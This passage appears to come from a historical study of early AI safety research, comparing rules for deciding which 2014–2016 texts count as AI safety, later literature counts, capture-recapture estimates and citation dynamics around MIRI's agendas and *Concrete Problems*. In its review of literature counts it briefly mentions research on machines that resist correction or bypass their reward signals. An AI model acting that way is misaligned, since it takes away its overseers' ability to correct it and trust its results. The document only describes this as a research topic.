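They divided existing responses to AI's social effects into three kinds. They put Bostrom's *Superintelligence* under "thought experiments", together with puzzles about which pedestrian a self-driving car should hit. A proposal for a "red button" to stop an AI system went under "deploy and comply", their name for the basic steps companies take to satisfy rules and avoid scrutiny. But the paper they cite for the proposal is technical safety research, and one of its authors, Stuart Armstrong, had also worked on the 2013 model of developer races. Their scheme has no category for such research, so the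 comment is a poor guide to what AI safety researchers were doing.

### Five ways to draw the boundary

Whether early AI safety omitted discrimination depends on the rule used to decide which texts count as early AI safety. Five rules are in common use, and they give different results for the same texts. The texts considered here are the legal essay by Barocas and Selbst, the ProPublica investigation, the technical paper by Hardt and colleagues, and *Concrete Problems*, which any sensible rule should include.

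*Self-description* classifies people by what they say they work on. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, used this rule for a survey of 93 researchers, who only had to identify themselves as working on AI safety or ethics, to avoid excluding people without an institution or a publication record. For 2014–2016, the rule admits only *Concrete Problems*, since the other three groups presented their subject as discrimination or bias. But the label was still unsettled. Amodei and colleagues preferred to speak of accidents, and noted that people often called the subject "AI safety" in public discussions. Some people who never used the label may not have known it.

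Under a *motive* rule, a text counts only if its authors had a particular aim. The 2017 funding review's test, an explicit aim of reducing existential risk, excludes all three fairness texts. Strictly applied, it would also make it doubtful whether *Concrete Problems* counts, because Amodei and colleagues wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents. The review avoided this result by also accepting projects that people in the field regarded as AI safety, so in practice it combined two rules.

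A *topic* rule needs a list of topics. If the list comes from the four agendas, the rule is circular, because anything the agendas left out falls outside the field and so can't count as an omission. If the topic is harm from AI systems, all four texts qualify, though ProPublica's investigation might be borderline, because COMPAS turns a questionnaire into a score and, as Crawford and Calo note, there is no consensus on what counts as AI.

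The *community* rule depends on who worked with whom and where they published. Nobody who wrote the fairness texts described here also co-wrote any of the four agendas. Barocas and Selbst published in a law review, and Angwin and colleagues worked for a news organisation, so this rule again leaves only *Concrete Problems*.

The last rule is about the kind of harm, and here the texts are surprisingly similar. Amodei and colleagues use "accidents" to mean unintended harms, and Barocas and Selbst call discrimination by algorithm "almost always an unintentional emergent property" of the algorithm's use. *Concrete Problems* lists poorly curated training data as one source of accidents, and such data can also cause an algorithm to inherit old prejudices.

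An example from Crawford and Calo fits both descriptions. A system for predicting complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although these patients were at high risk. The hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who needed further care. Crawford and Calo wanted someone to examine the hospital's guidelines and insurance policies. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called the system's mistake an accident.

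The match is only partial. An accident, by their definition, is unexpected, and a court that kept using COMPAS after May 2016 could hardly be surprised by its pattern of errors. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that some disparities would remain however well the designers did their job. In such cases someone has to choose who bears the errors, because there is no mistake to correct. If the only harm that counts is human extinction, none of the fairness texts qualifies as early AI safety.

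| Rule | Barocas and Selbst | Angwin and colleagues | Hardt and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Level of coverage for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | out | out | out | in | mentioned |
| Motive: reducing existential risk | out | out | out | doubtful | mentioned at most |
| Topic: harm from AI systems | in | in, if COMPAS is AI | in | in | worked on |
| Community | out | out | out | in | mentioned |
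| Kind of harm: unintended | in | in | in | in | worked on |
| Kind of harm: extinction | out | out | out | partly | mentioned at most |

Nobody disputes what any of these texts contain, yet discrimination moves from the second level to the fifth.

### The case for counting fairness research

People who want to count fairness research as early AI safety can point to shared methods. In their section on side effects, Amodei and colleagues explain that an objective covering one aspect of the world may "implicitly express indifference" to everything else, so a robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its way. A bank that trains a system only to predict defaults accurately makes a similar mistake, because nothing in the objective concerns how errors fall on different groups. The remedies are also similar, since designers can penalise the robot for changing its surroundings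 and require the bank's system to meet a fairness criterion.

Researchers soon treated the two problems together. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) offers a general approach to preventing undesirable behaviour and applies it to discrimination. It measures discrimination much as Hardt and colleagues had.

Another argument for counting fairness research is that it studied harm that was already happening. Judges in several American states saw risk scores before sentencing. In 2015 Google had to change an image-recognition system that had labelled a black couple as gorillas. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* was imaginary. If AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, it seems odd to include research on an imaginary robot and exclude research on a tool used in courts. Defenders of the agendas can reply that the robot stands for problems they expected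 to grow as machines became more capable. That is a good reason to study the robot, but it doesn't make research on risk scores a different subject.

*Concrete Problems* itself helps neither side much, because Amodei and colleagues supported fairness research but kept it separate from accidents.

### The case against

Fairness researchers had different aims as well as different colleagues. Barocas and Selbst wanted to show where discrimination law falls short, and Angwin and colleagues wanted to hold courts and a company to account. Some also opposed the concerns that had led to the founding of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Counting Crawford and Calo as AI safety researchers would treat critics of the field as members and credit the field with work they did partly in protest.

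Counting fairness research as early AI safety can also hide what the AI safety community neglected. Suppose the community wrote 100 documents, none of them about discrimination, and a historian adds 50 papers on the subject by fairness researchers. Discrimination's attention share rises from zero to 33%, although the community's own work hasn't changed. Adding those papers would also cut the share for races between AI developers by a third, which could make that topic look neglected.

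This second objection is persuasive when the question is what a particular group of people overlooked. MIRI can't take credit for a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, so citing the theorem doesn't defend MIRI. Citing the Future of Life Institute's survey doesn't help either, because its line about race, class and gender is about incomes after automation. The fair conclusion is that the people who wrote the agendas knew about discrimination by mid-2016 at the latest and left it to others.

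But if the question is whether anyone was working to prevent this harm, the objection doesn't apply, and the wider rules are the right ones. A critic can't switch between the two definitions, for example by using the wide one to say that AI safety should have studied discrimination and the narrow one to say that it did not.

### Two later measurements

Two studies have since tried to measure how separate safety and ethics research are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that did not belong. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) contained both.

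They then examined who wrote papers together. In their network, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random, the figure would have been 21.5%.

The divide looks less sharp in other figures from the study. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had published on both sides or written a mixed paper. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. With random labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people reflects the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

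*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) studied what the papers are about by having language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. This yielded 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11% of the safety abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

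Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They can't establish this from their numbers alone, because they defined safety as work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, and classified most research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge that the separation is therefore partly "true by construction" and offer three further measures that they consider independent of the labels. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers count as safety. A better one is the vocabulary of papers that focus on race. Of 254 such papers, wherever they appeared, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety.

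The two studies also show how much the boundary matters. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels, but only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called safety met their own narrower definition. They put most of the rest into classes for reliability or general machine learning.

### What the later figures say about 2014–2016

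Neither study includes any papers from the period, and Roytburg and Miller say they excluded earlier foundational work, which they list as a limitation. The figures show that two separate communities existed by the early 2020s, but not whether they were already separate in 2015 or moved apart as each grew and got its own conferences. The main fairness conference did not meet until 2018, so nobody could repeat either count for 2014–2016 with the same list of venues.

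Later definitions don't fit early work well either. Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys that build on the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, so they inherited the line Amodei and colleagues drew in 2016 between accidents and fairness. That line explains some of the gap they found. *Whose Safety?* puts the robustness of narrow systems in a separate class from safety. Nearly all systems in 2016 were narrow, so its definition would exclude much of the research on unfamiliar conditions, one of the five problems.

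Asking today's researchers would not help much. The people Bo and colleagues surveyed had worked in the area for 4.4 years on average, so most must have started after 2016.

The later counts are still useful as a warning against relying on conference papers for the early years. In 2020 Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers at the ten conferences they studied. Safety research was probably no more common at such conferences in 2014–2016, when much of it appeared in technical reports and on forums. A historian who relied on conference papers from those years might conclude that fairness was nearly all of AI safety, or that AI safety barely existed.

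A more direct test would compare lists of people from the time. A historian could list everyone who wrote one of the agendas, won a grant from the Future of Life Institute or spoke at its Puerto Rico conference, then list the speakers at the first three FAT/ML workshops and count the people on both lists. The overlap would show how separate the communities were before either had much reason to argue over who belonged to it.

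## How inclusion rules changed the results of later literature counts

Several groups have counted papers on AI safety since 2020 to see how fast the field was growing or what it worked on. Each had to decide where to look and which papers belonged, and these decisions sometimes determined the result. The counts mostly cover years after 2016, but a historian studying 2014–2016 would face the same decisions.

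*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020, catalogues about 930 items on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. About 360 are articles, books, reports and other formal papers that 17 safety organisations, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, produced from 2016 to 2020. Riedel and Deibel tried to make this part nearly complete. The rest are blog posts, older works and papers from elsewhere, which they collected less thoroughly.

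### An apparent fall in 2020

Riedel and Deibel separated technical research, on how to design and understand AI systems, from "meta" research on subjects such as forecasting and governance. In the nearly complete part of the catalogue, the number of technical papers fell by almost a third between 2019 and 2020. The fall shrinks or disappears in a wider corpus.

| Technical research counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
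|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Formal papers from elsewhere (second row minus first) | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| Figures given for web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The wording around the last row leaves unclear whether the figures of 125 and 161 are for blog posts alone or for blog posts and formal papers together. The total rises either way, by 12% in the first case and 29% in the second. But a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper, and Riedel and Deibel called their process for choosing posts "very haphazard", so the rise is poor evidence that research grew.

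They considered several explanations for the fall. Most of it was in conference papers, which suggests the pandemic was a cause, but conference papers on governance and similar subjects increased that year. They might also not yet have found all the recent papers. They relied on organisations to send lists of their work, and on the references in review articles, which can't include anything published later. These methods would undercount the latest year in almost any bibliography, but that does not explain why only technical research fell. They drew no firm conclusion.

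Their dating convention also moves papers between years. They date a preprint by when it first appeared until a journal or publisher accepts it, and then by when it was published. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available by 2017, therefore counts as research from 2020. In their list of sources, they date MIRI's first agenda to 2017, when it came out as a book chapter, although MIRI had released it in December 2014. Anyone who sorted such a list by year would find one of the four agendas missing from 2014–2016.

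### The motive rule

Riedel and Deibel included a paper in their database only if it was "directly motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI go well and contributed something to it. They left out any paper that somebody would probably have written without that concern. There was far too much work relevant to safety to include all of it. They did not require a paper to mention transformative AI, because some researchers worked in places where the subject would have seemed too strange.

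In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel explained that "motivated" referred to whether the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not to the author's feelings.

A commenter called Jacob, apparently the Jacob Steinhardt who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, objected that people who judge motive tend to rely on an organisation's name. The database included one paper by Dan Hendrycks but not another from the same year that had four times as many citations. Jacob said the main difference was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel agreed that the list favoured safety organisations and added the missing paper, but expected to remove it at the next review because its concerns were too near-term. By the same standard, Riedel would also have removed most of DeepMind's similar papers.

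The commenter then imagined a small group at MIRI writing about neural network verification and getting little attention. The count would probably have included their papers, even though it left out the academic papers that actually made the subject popular. Riedel thought this was possible, partly because MIRI would have stated the connection to advanced AI explicitly. Riedel also admitted that such a statement could mislead a non-expert.

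If the rule were applied to 2014–2016, the count would also partly measure where the Future of Life Institute's money went. Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organisation if it acknowledged the organisation's funding, and the Institute was one of their 17 organisations. In 2015 the Institute gave grants to university researchers who studied how learning systems cope with unfamiliar conditions. The rule could count one paper on this subject and exclude a very similar one because only one author had a grant.

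An experiment gives some idea of how hard the rule is to apply. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) used the database as one of eleven tests for language models and also gave the tests to people. Crowd workers got written instructions and 50 labelled examples, then labelled 100 more items, with five workers voting on each. They scored 0.609 on this test, compared with an average of 0.735 across all eleven. A perfect score is 1, and always choosing the most common label scores 0.344. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did slightly better than the workers on this test, with 0.656. Specialists would presumably do better than crowd workers, but people with only the rule's wording and some examples can't reliably reproduce the database.

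Some of the labels are puzzling even given the rule. *TAI safety research*, a sample of the database on Hugging Face, labels a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom as safety research. The paper is about the chance of a physical catastrophe, such as a microscopic black hole, destroying the Earth, and its abstract does not mention AI. The sample does not give that label to a 2020 paper on whether intelligent life is rare in the universe. Mistakes like this matter little in a catalogue of 930 items, but in a count of a rare topic, mislabelling two or three papers could change whether anyone appears to have worked on it.

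### Why the analysis starts in 2016

Riedel and Deibel left everything before 2016 out of their analysis because complete coverage would have taken too much work. Many organisations had no full record of their earlier output. A chart that starts in 2016 is therefore no evidence that little happened before then.

The cut removes 2014 and 2015 from the 2014 to 2016 period, and with them *Superintelligence* and the article by Russell and colleagues. It also removes the evidence for any change within the period. If papers on some danger were common in 2014 and rare in 2016, the analysis would show only that they were rare.

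The database does contain older items, but Riedel and Deibel found many items through the bibliographies of other works, including MIRI's first agenda, the Future of Life Institute's survey and the article by Russell and colleagues. An early paper was therefore more likely to be included if one of these works had cited it. Someone who used the database to check what the agendas had overlooked would partly be checking the agendas against their own reference lists.

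### A fall that came from the collection method

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, also found a fall in the number of papers. They had collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where researchers share papers, often before review. The number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019, while the number of posts kept rising. They suspected that they had missed recent work because they had built their arXiv list by extending Riedel and Deibel's from 2020.

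To test this, they trained a simple classifier on the titles and abstracts of the 707 papers and of 1,679 others that these papers had cited. Given one paper from each group, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher three times out of four (an AUC of 0.75). They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 that scored above a chosen threshold. With these included, the number of arXiv papers grew as quickly as the number of forum posts, and the fall disappeared.

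The new curve is only a rough guide to how fast the field grew. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 3% of irrelevant papers. If the number of irrelevant papers in the AI section rises from 5,000 a year to 20,000, the number wrongly accepted rises from 150 to 600, which adds 450 papers to the yearly count even if nobody does any more safety research.

Kirchner and colleagues also sorted the articles into five groups by their wording. Theoretical work, including work on governance and on how to learn human values, was mostly on the forum, and applied work on learning systems was mostly on arXiv. A critic who read only the arXiv papers could conclude that the field neglected governance, while one who read only the forum could conclude that it ran few experiments.

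Neither source suits the earlier period. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, so some of the growth after 2017 may come from researchers having a new place to post. Kirchner and colleagues also collected about 28,000 posts from LessWrong, but used them as a baseline and not as alignment research. In 2014–2016 LessWrong was one of the main places where people discussed AI safety, so the same design would leave much of the evidence from those years out of the alignment research count.

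Counting articles also gives prolific writers more weight. Of the 988 articles in the group on theoretical foundations, Stuart Armstrong has 154, Scott Garrabrant has 95 and Abram Demski has 94. If few of these were joint work, three people wrote about a third of the group. The group's large share of the corpus is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers cared about the subject.

### Search terms that shape the answer

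In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers for records that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "data". They found 2,666 records this way and another 117 by *snowball sampling*, which means following citations from a few chosen seed papers. After reading the records, they kept 383.

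The largest group of these papers is about noise and outliers, the errors and odd cases in data that cause systems to make mistakes. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains papers on machines that resist correction or bypass their reward signals, and the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a broad field, close to ordinary engineering safety, and that people are wrong to identify it mainly with existential risk.

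The search terms account for some of this result. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate outliers, so the search was bound to find many papers about such methods. One paper in the review, from the *Journal of Process Control*, offers a "robust supervised subspace learning approach" to prediction. It would probably exist even if nobody had ever worried about advanced AI, so Riedel and Deibel's rule would exclude it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also considered motive, but they checked whether a paper's stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI algorithms, a test that many papers excluded by Riedel and Deibel's rule can pass.

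The 11 seeds included *Concrete Problems* and the article by Russell and colleagues, but nothing by MIRI. Some of MIRI's work was still included, such as a 2015 paper on machines that accept correction. The choice of seeds probably had little effect on the totals, since the seeds supplied only 4% of the records. However, choosing a paper as a seed can make it better known.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge their review's main limitation, which is that it leaves out most preprints and the "extensive discussions" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They call these forums central platforms for certain communities and ask readers to interpret the findings with caution. Such caveats are easily lost in summaries. The study describes its literature as "primarily" peer-reviewed, but Kasirzadeh's own summary in Tech Policy Press, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, calls all 383 papers peer-reviewed.

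In an earlier count, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 and reported hardly any on AI policy before 2018. But they searched for policy papers with only two phrases, "AI policy" and "AI governance", so the 2013 model of developer races would count as policy only if its record contained one of them. They also put papers on "existential risk" and AI, and on "superintelligence" and risk, under ethics, whereas Silva and Oduro, in *Whose Safety?*, counted work on catastrophic risk as safety. The same paper could therefore be evidence of growth in ethics in one count and in safety in the other.

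Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. This kept irrelevant papers out but didn't measure how many relevant ones they had missed. They noted that much interesting work appears only in blogs and the comments under them.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

A bibliographer can estimate the number of missing items from the overlap between two lists. Epidemiologists call this method *capture-recapture* and use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to searches of the medical literature.

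Suppose one list of AI risks has 20 entries, another has 30, and 12 risks are on both. Together they contain 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 different risks. The first list includes 12 of the second list's 30, or 40%. If it includes the same proportion of all the risks people had considered, then its 20 entries are 40% of the total, and the total is 50:

estimated total = (entries in first list × entries in second list) / entries in both = 20 × 30 / 12 = 50

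On this estimate, 12 risks are missing from both lists. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers, adds one to each of the three figures and subtracts one from the result, giving an estimated total of 49. The 40% is also an estimate of the first list's recording probability, *r*, because it is the share of risks known from elsewhere that the list contains.

The method requires the two lists to be independent, and shared authorship usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose people had considered 100 risks. Two independent lists of 20 and 30 would have about six in common, since the second list would contain about 30% of the first. But if someone who helped write both lists carried six more risks from one to the other, the overlap would be 12. Because doubling the overlap halves the estimate, the formula would give 50 instead of 100, and a reader would think that 12 risks were missing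 from both lists when the true number was 62.

The estimate can be just as wrong when the authors have never met, because some risks are easier to write about than others. Suppose 40 of the 100 risks are prominent and 60 are obscure. One list has 20 risks, 18 prominent and 2 obscure. The other has 30, 26 prominent and 4 obscure. On average they will share about 12, nearly all of them prominent, so the estimate is again about 50. Risks that everyone kept secret or took for granted have almost no chance of being on either list, so the method can't detect them.

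Some errors make the estimate too high. MIRI preferred problems that few others were studying, and avoiding topics on an earlier list reduces the overlap. The overlap also shrinks when a reader doesn't notice that two names refer to the same problem. If a reader finds only 10 of 12 real matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 60, and if a generous reader counts 15, it falls to 40. The medical researchers had a simpler version of this problem. Reviews cite the same article in slightly different ways, which exact matching would have missed, so the researchers used software that accepts near matches. Such software can't determine whether *distributional shift* is the same problem as *inductive ambiguity identification*.

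The method can fail badly, as the two agendas of mid-2016 show. *Concrete Problems* lists five problems and MIRI's second agenda lists eight. By the rough matching in MIRI's own map, four are on both lists, so there are nine different problems. The estimated total is 5 × 8 / 4 = 10, which would mean that the two agendas together missed only one problem. Yet developer races, economic effects and the moral status of digital minds had all reached the "argued" level elsewhere by then. At best, the estimate applies to technical problems that researchers could start on at once, and it is probably too low even for those, because the two agendas were not independent.

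For the same reason, a historian should not use the overlap between Kirchner and colleagues' list of arXiv papers and Riedel and Deibel's database to estimate how much both missed. The list began as a copy of the database, so the overlap would be very large and the estimate would be close to zero.

### What a count for 2014–2016 would need

A historian counting the research of 2014–2016 would have to start from the places where people wrote at the time, including LessWrong, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum and personal blogs, as well as papers, agendas and grant summaries. The historian should count each type of source separately, because a combined total of blog posts and books means very little. They should also record when each item first appeared and take its text from a copy saved at the time.

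The search terms should also come from the period. Researchers then wrote about "daemons", "domesticity" and "friendly AI", and a search for today's terms would miss that work. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded to include matters such as mental wellbeing. A historian who uses the present meaning would count as omissions topics that nobody in 2015 would have considered part of the subject.

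No single inclusion rule will satisfy everyone, so the count should record enough about each item for others to apply their own. Riedel and Deibel did part of this by labelling borderline papers in their library and keeping many of the papers they rejected, so another researcher can repeat the count with a looser rule. A count for 2014–2016 could also record each author's stated aim, funder and place of publication. At least two people should classify the same sample separately and publish how often they agreed.

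The formal literature of those years is small enough to read in full. A random sample of a few hundred forum posts would be enough for all but the rarest topics.

Language models now make it practical to read everything. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built this way, but the database omits 2014–2016, and its creator was still working out how to include forum posts. Recent training text also reveals which dangers later became famous, so hindsight can distort a model's judgements as it does a human reader's. People should therefore check a sample of the model's decisions, including some about problems that never materialised.

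## How some texts came to count as foundational

A *foundational text* is one that later readers treat as a starting point of the field, whatever its standing when it appeared. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom with first describing alignment as a preventive agenda separate from building more capable AI, and says that Russell and colleagues and Amodei and colleagues later elaborated it. This account omits both of MIRI's agendas, although MIRI had defined "aligned" when it announced the first in December 2014. A historian who chooses sources from such accounts may pick texts that became famous later and miss some that people relied on at the time.

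### How citations accumulate

Sociologists have long suspected that scientists who are already famous find it easier to become more so. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that well-known scientists get too much credit for joint papers and for discoveries that an obscure scientist also made at about the same time. Merton named the effect after a verse in Matthew's gospel, "unto every one that hath shall be given". He trusted the laureates because they had gained from the effect themselves. He also thought a famous name helped new work get noticed, since a study had found that any one chemist read only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals.

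In 1976 Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, gave the idea a mathematical form. *Cumulative advantage* means that a paper with many citations is more likely to get the next one. The simplest model has two equally good papers, A and B, which start with one citation each. (Price thought it reasonable to count publication itself as the first.) If A has *a* citations and B has *b*, then

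chance that A gets the next citation = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. If A gets it, A has two of the three citations and a 2/3 chance of getting the next. The chance that A gets both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. B has the same chance of getting both, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each paper gets one.

The same holds for any number of new citations, *n*. Each order in which A gets *k* of them has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying this number by the probability of each order gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*, so all splits are equally likely.

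After 98 new citations, the papers have 100 between them, and a split of 99 to 1 is as likely as 50 to 50. In 50 of the 99 possible splits, one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other. If each citing author had tossed a coin instead, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a million.

Early citations matter most. If one of two equally good papers leads the other by seven citations to three, it has a 91% chance of being ahead in the long run.

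Price disliked that in models like this, every citation for A makes B's prospects worse. He thought an author's failure to cite a paper should not count against it, because nobody notices the failure. In his simplest version, a paper with *n* citations gets another with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and otherwise its count stops for good. Of 1,000 identical papers, 500 would get no citations, about 91 would get ten or more, and about ten would get a hundred or more. In this model too, a few papers become famous without being better than the rest.

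### Reviews, reading lists and famous authors

When reviewers start their search from papers that became well known early, they bring those papers more readers and citations. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from a set of papers that included *Concrete Problems* but nothing by MIRI. Anyone who learns the field from that review will probably look up those papers and may cite them.

Such choices have more influence as the field grows. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications had increased since 2016, and Juric and colleagues date the rise to 2015. Most people who could cite a text from 2014–2016 therefore entered the field after it came out and had to rely on someone else's selection.

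A course reading list has a fixed number of places. Merton illustrated this problem with the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and so never admitted Descartes or Molière. He called their position "the 41st chair". Suppose a course has room for eight early texts and takes 500 students a year. After five years the eighth text has had up to 2,500 readers and the ninth has had none from the course, even if the teacher could hardly choose between them.

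Short introductions have an advantage in becoming foundational because they are easier to assign in a weekly class. Two years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Sodhani (2018) still recommended it as "an excellent introduction" in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's long survey, with its numbered questions, would be much harder to assign.

Later fame can also change how people see earlier work. Merton found that when a junior scientist later does important work, colleagues think better of that scientist's part in earlier joint papers. Amodei and Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021, so people now read *Concrete Problems* partly to find out what the two thought in 2016.

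### The four agendas in 2017 and since

At the end of the period, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute compiled a much larger map of the subject for the Asilomar conference. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which he last edited on 2 January, has more than 430 references. A note on the first page acknowledges that it "borrows heavily" from four documents: MIRI's two agendas, *Concrete Problems* and the Future of Life Institute's own research priorities. The table compares this with two later selections.

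| Agenda | Main source for the *Landscape*, 2017 | Seed for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | In Navaie's account of origins, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's first, 2014 | yes | no | no |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | yes | yes | yes |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | yes | yes | yes |
| MIRI's second, 2016 | yes | no | no |

Three documents are too few to prove a general change. Mallah also received comments from Soares, Tegmark, Christiano and Taylor, so each agenda had at least one author who could object if he left it out. Still, Mallah was well informed and treated all four agendas as main sources in January 2017, while both later selections include only the two that did not come from MIRI.

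*Concrete Problems* had the strongest start, because Google and OpenAI both promoted it when it came out. Olah (2016) told Google's readers in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Christiano and Brockman, writing for OpenAI in *Concrete AI safety problems*, said more modestly that "many of the problems are not new". Conn had published the interview with Amodei by the end of August. All this publicity came in the paper's first ten weeks, when, according to the model, publicity would add most to the final count.

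Later neglect of MIRI's work can't have caused the doubts about it, because Soares was already responding to Open Philanthropy's mostly unimpressed reviewers in September 2016, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

Citation counts are hard to compare. SciSpace, a search service for research papers, lists 70 citations for the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. It has two records for *Superintelligence*, one with about 1,500 citations and one with 790. The book has about 33 times as many citations as the agenda if no citing work appears in both records, and about 21 times as many if every work in the smaller record is also in the larger. The SciSpace page is undated, so these figures can be compared with one another but not with counts from elsewhere.

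Both ratios probably overstate the book's lead among safety researchers, because philosophers, lawyers and journalists also cite Bostrom. Riedel and Deibel had the same problem when they ranked safety papers. They warn in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* that borderline papers on subjects such as self-driving cars have wider audiences and can dominate the top of the list.

### One agenda under two titles

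The figure of 70 is also probably too low, because it is for a 2017 book chapter, which is only one of the agenda's three versions. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, MIRI released the first version on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and edited it in June 2015 for an anthology that came out in May 2017. On 15 July 2016 MIRI edited it again and renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, so that people would not confuse it with the second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which came out later that month.

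A search by title finds only part of the first agenda's history. The online bibliography at stafforini.com still lists Soares and Fallenstein's paper under its old title, while SciSpace uses the new title and the year 2017. Fallenstein's first name also changes, from Benja on the first two versions to Benya on the third.

Splitting a text's citations between two database records makes the text look less cited than it is, which also makes it less likely to be cited again. Suppose two texts have 20 citations each, but a database divides one text's citations equally between two records. If readers see only one record for each text and choose in proportion to the counts shown, 10 and 20, the divided text gets the next citation with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2.

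MIRI's website is even more misleading, because it lists Soares and Fallenstein's paper under its 2016 title with the date 2014. Anyone who follows that entry will read the revised text, which lacks the sentence about cutting corners, and conclude that the 2014 paper didn't mention developer races. MIRI keeps a copy of the paper under its old title in a folder called "obsolete".

In August 2016 MIRI was presenting the second agenda as a new project. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, reports that MIRI cancelled the agenda when "Jessica and Patrick" left, meaning Jessica Taylor and, presumably, her co-author Patrick LaVictoire. The page mentions this only in passing and gives no date or source, so it is weak evidence for why the work stopped.

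If the report is right, the cancellation would also have reduced the agenda's citations. Researchers who stay with a programme write follow-up papers that cite the document that started it. Five such papers would give an agenda six citations, counting publication as one, while a rival without them would have one. In the two-paper model, an agenda leading six to one has a 98% chance of being ahead in the long run. The agenda by Taylor and colleagues may therefore have faded because its authors changed jobs, regardless of the quality of its eight problems.

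### Closed websites and rescued pages

A text must also survive before anyone can cite it. Three of the places where people published in 2014–2016 have since closed or moved.

- *Arbital* ended as an active project in 2017. Its pages stayed online, but the site became slow and unreliable. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved the public pages to LessWrong.
- *The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* gave way to the Alignment Forum in 2018, and its posts moved there.
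- *The Future of Humanity Institute* closed in April 2024. Its website still has records of publications, but some are in poor condition. The entry for *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), gives the date as "null 2015" and refers readers to a conference website for the paper.

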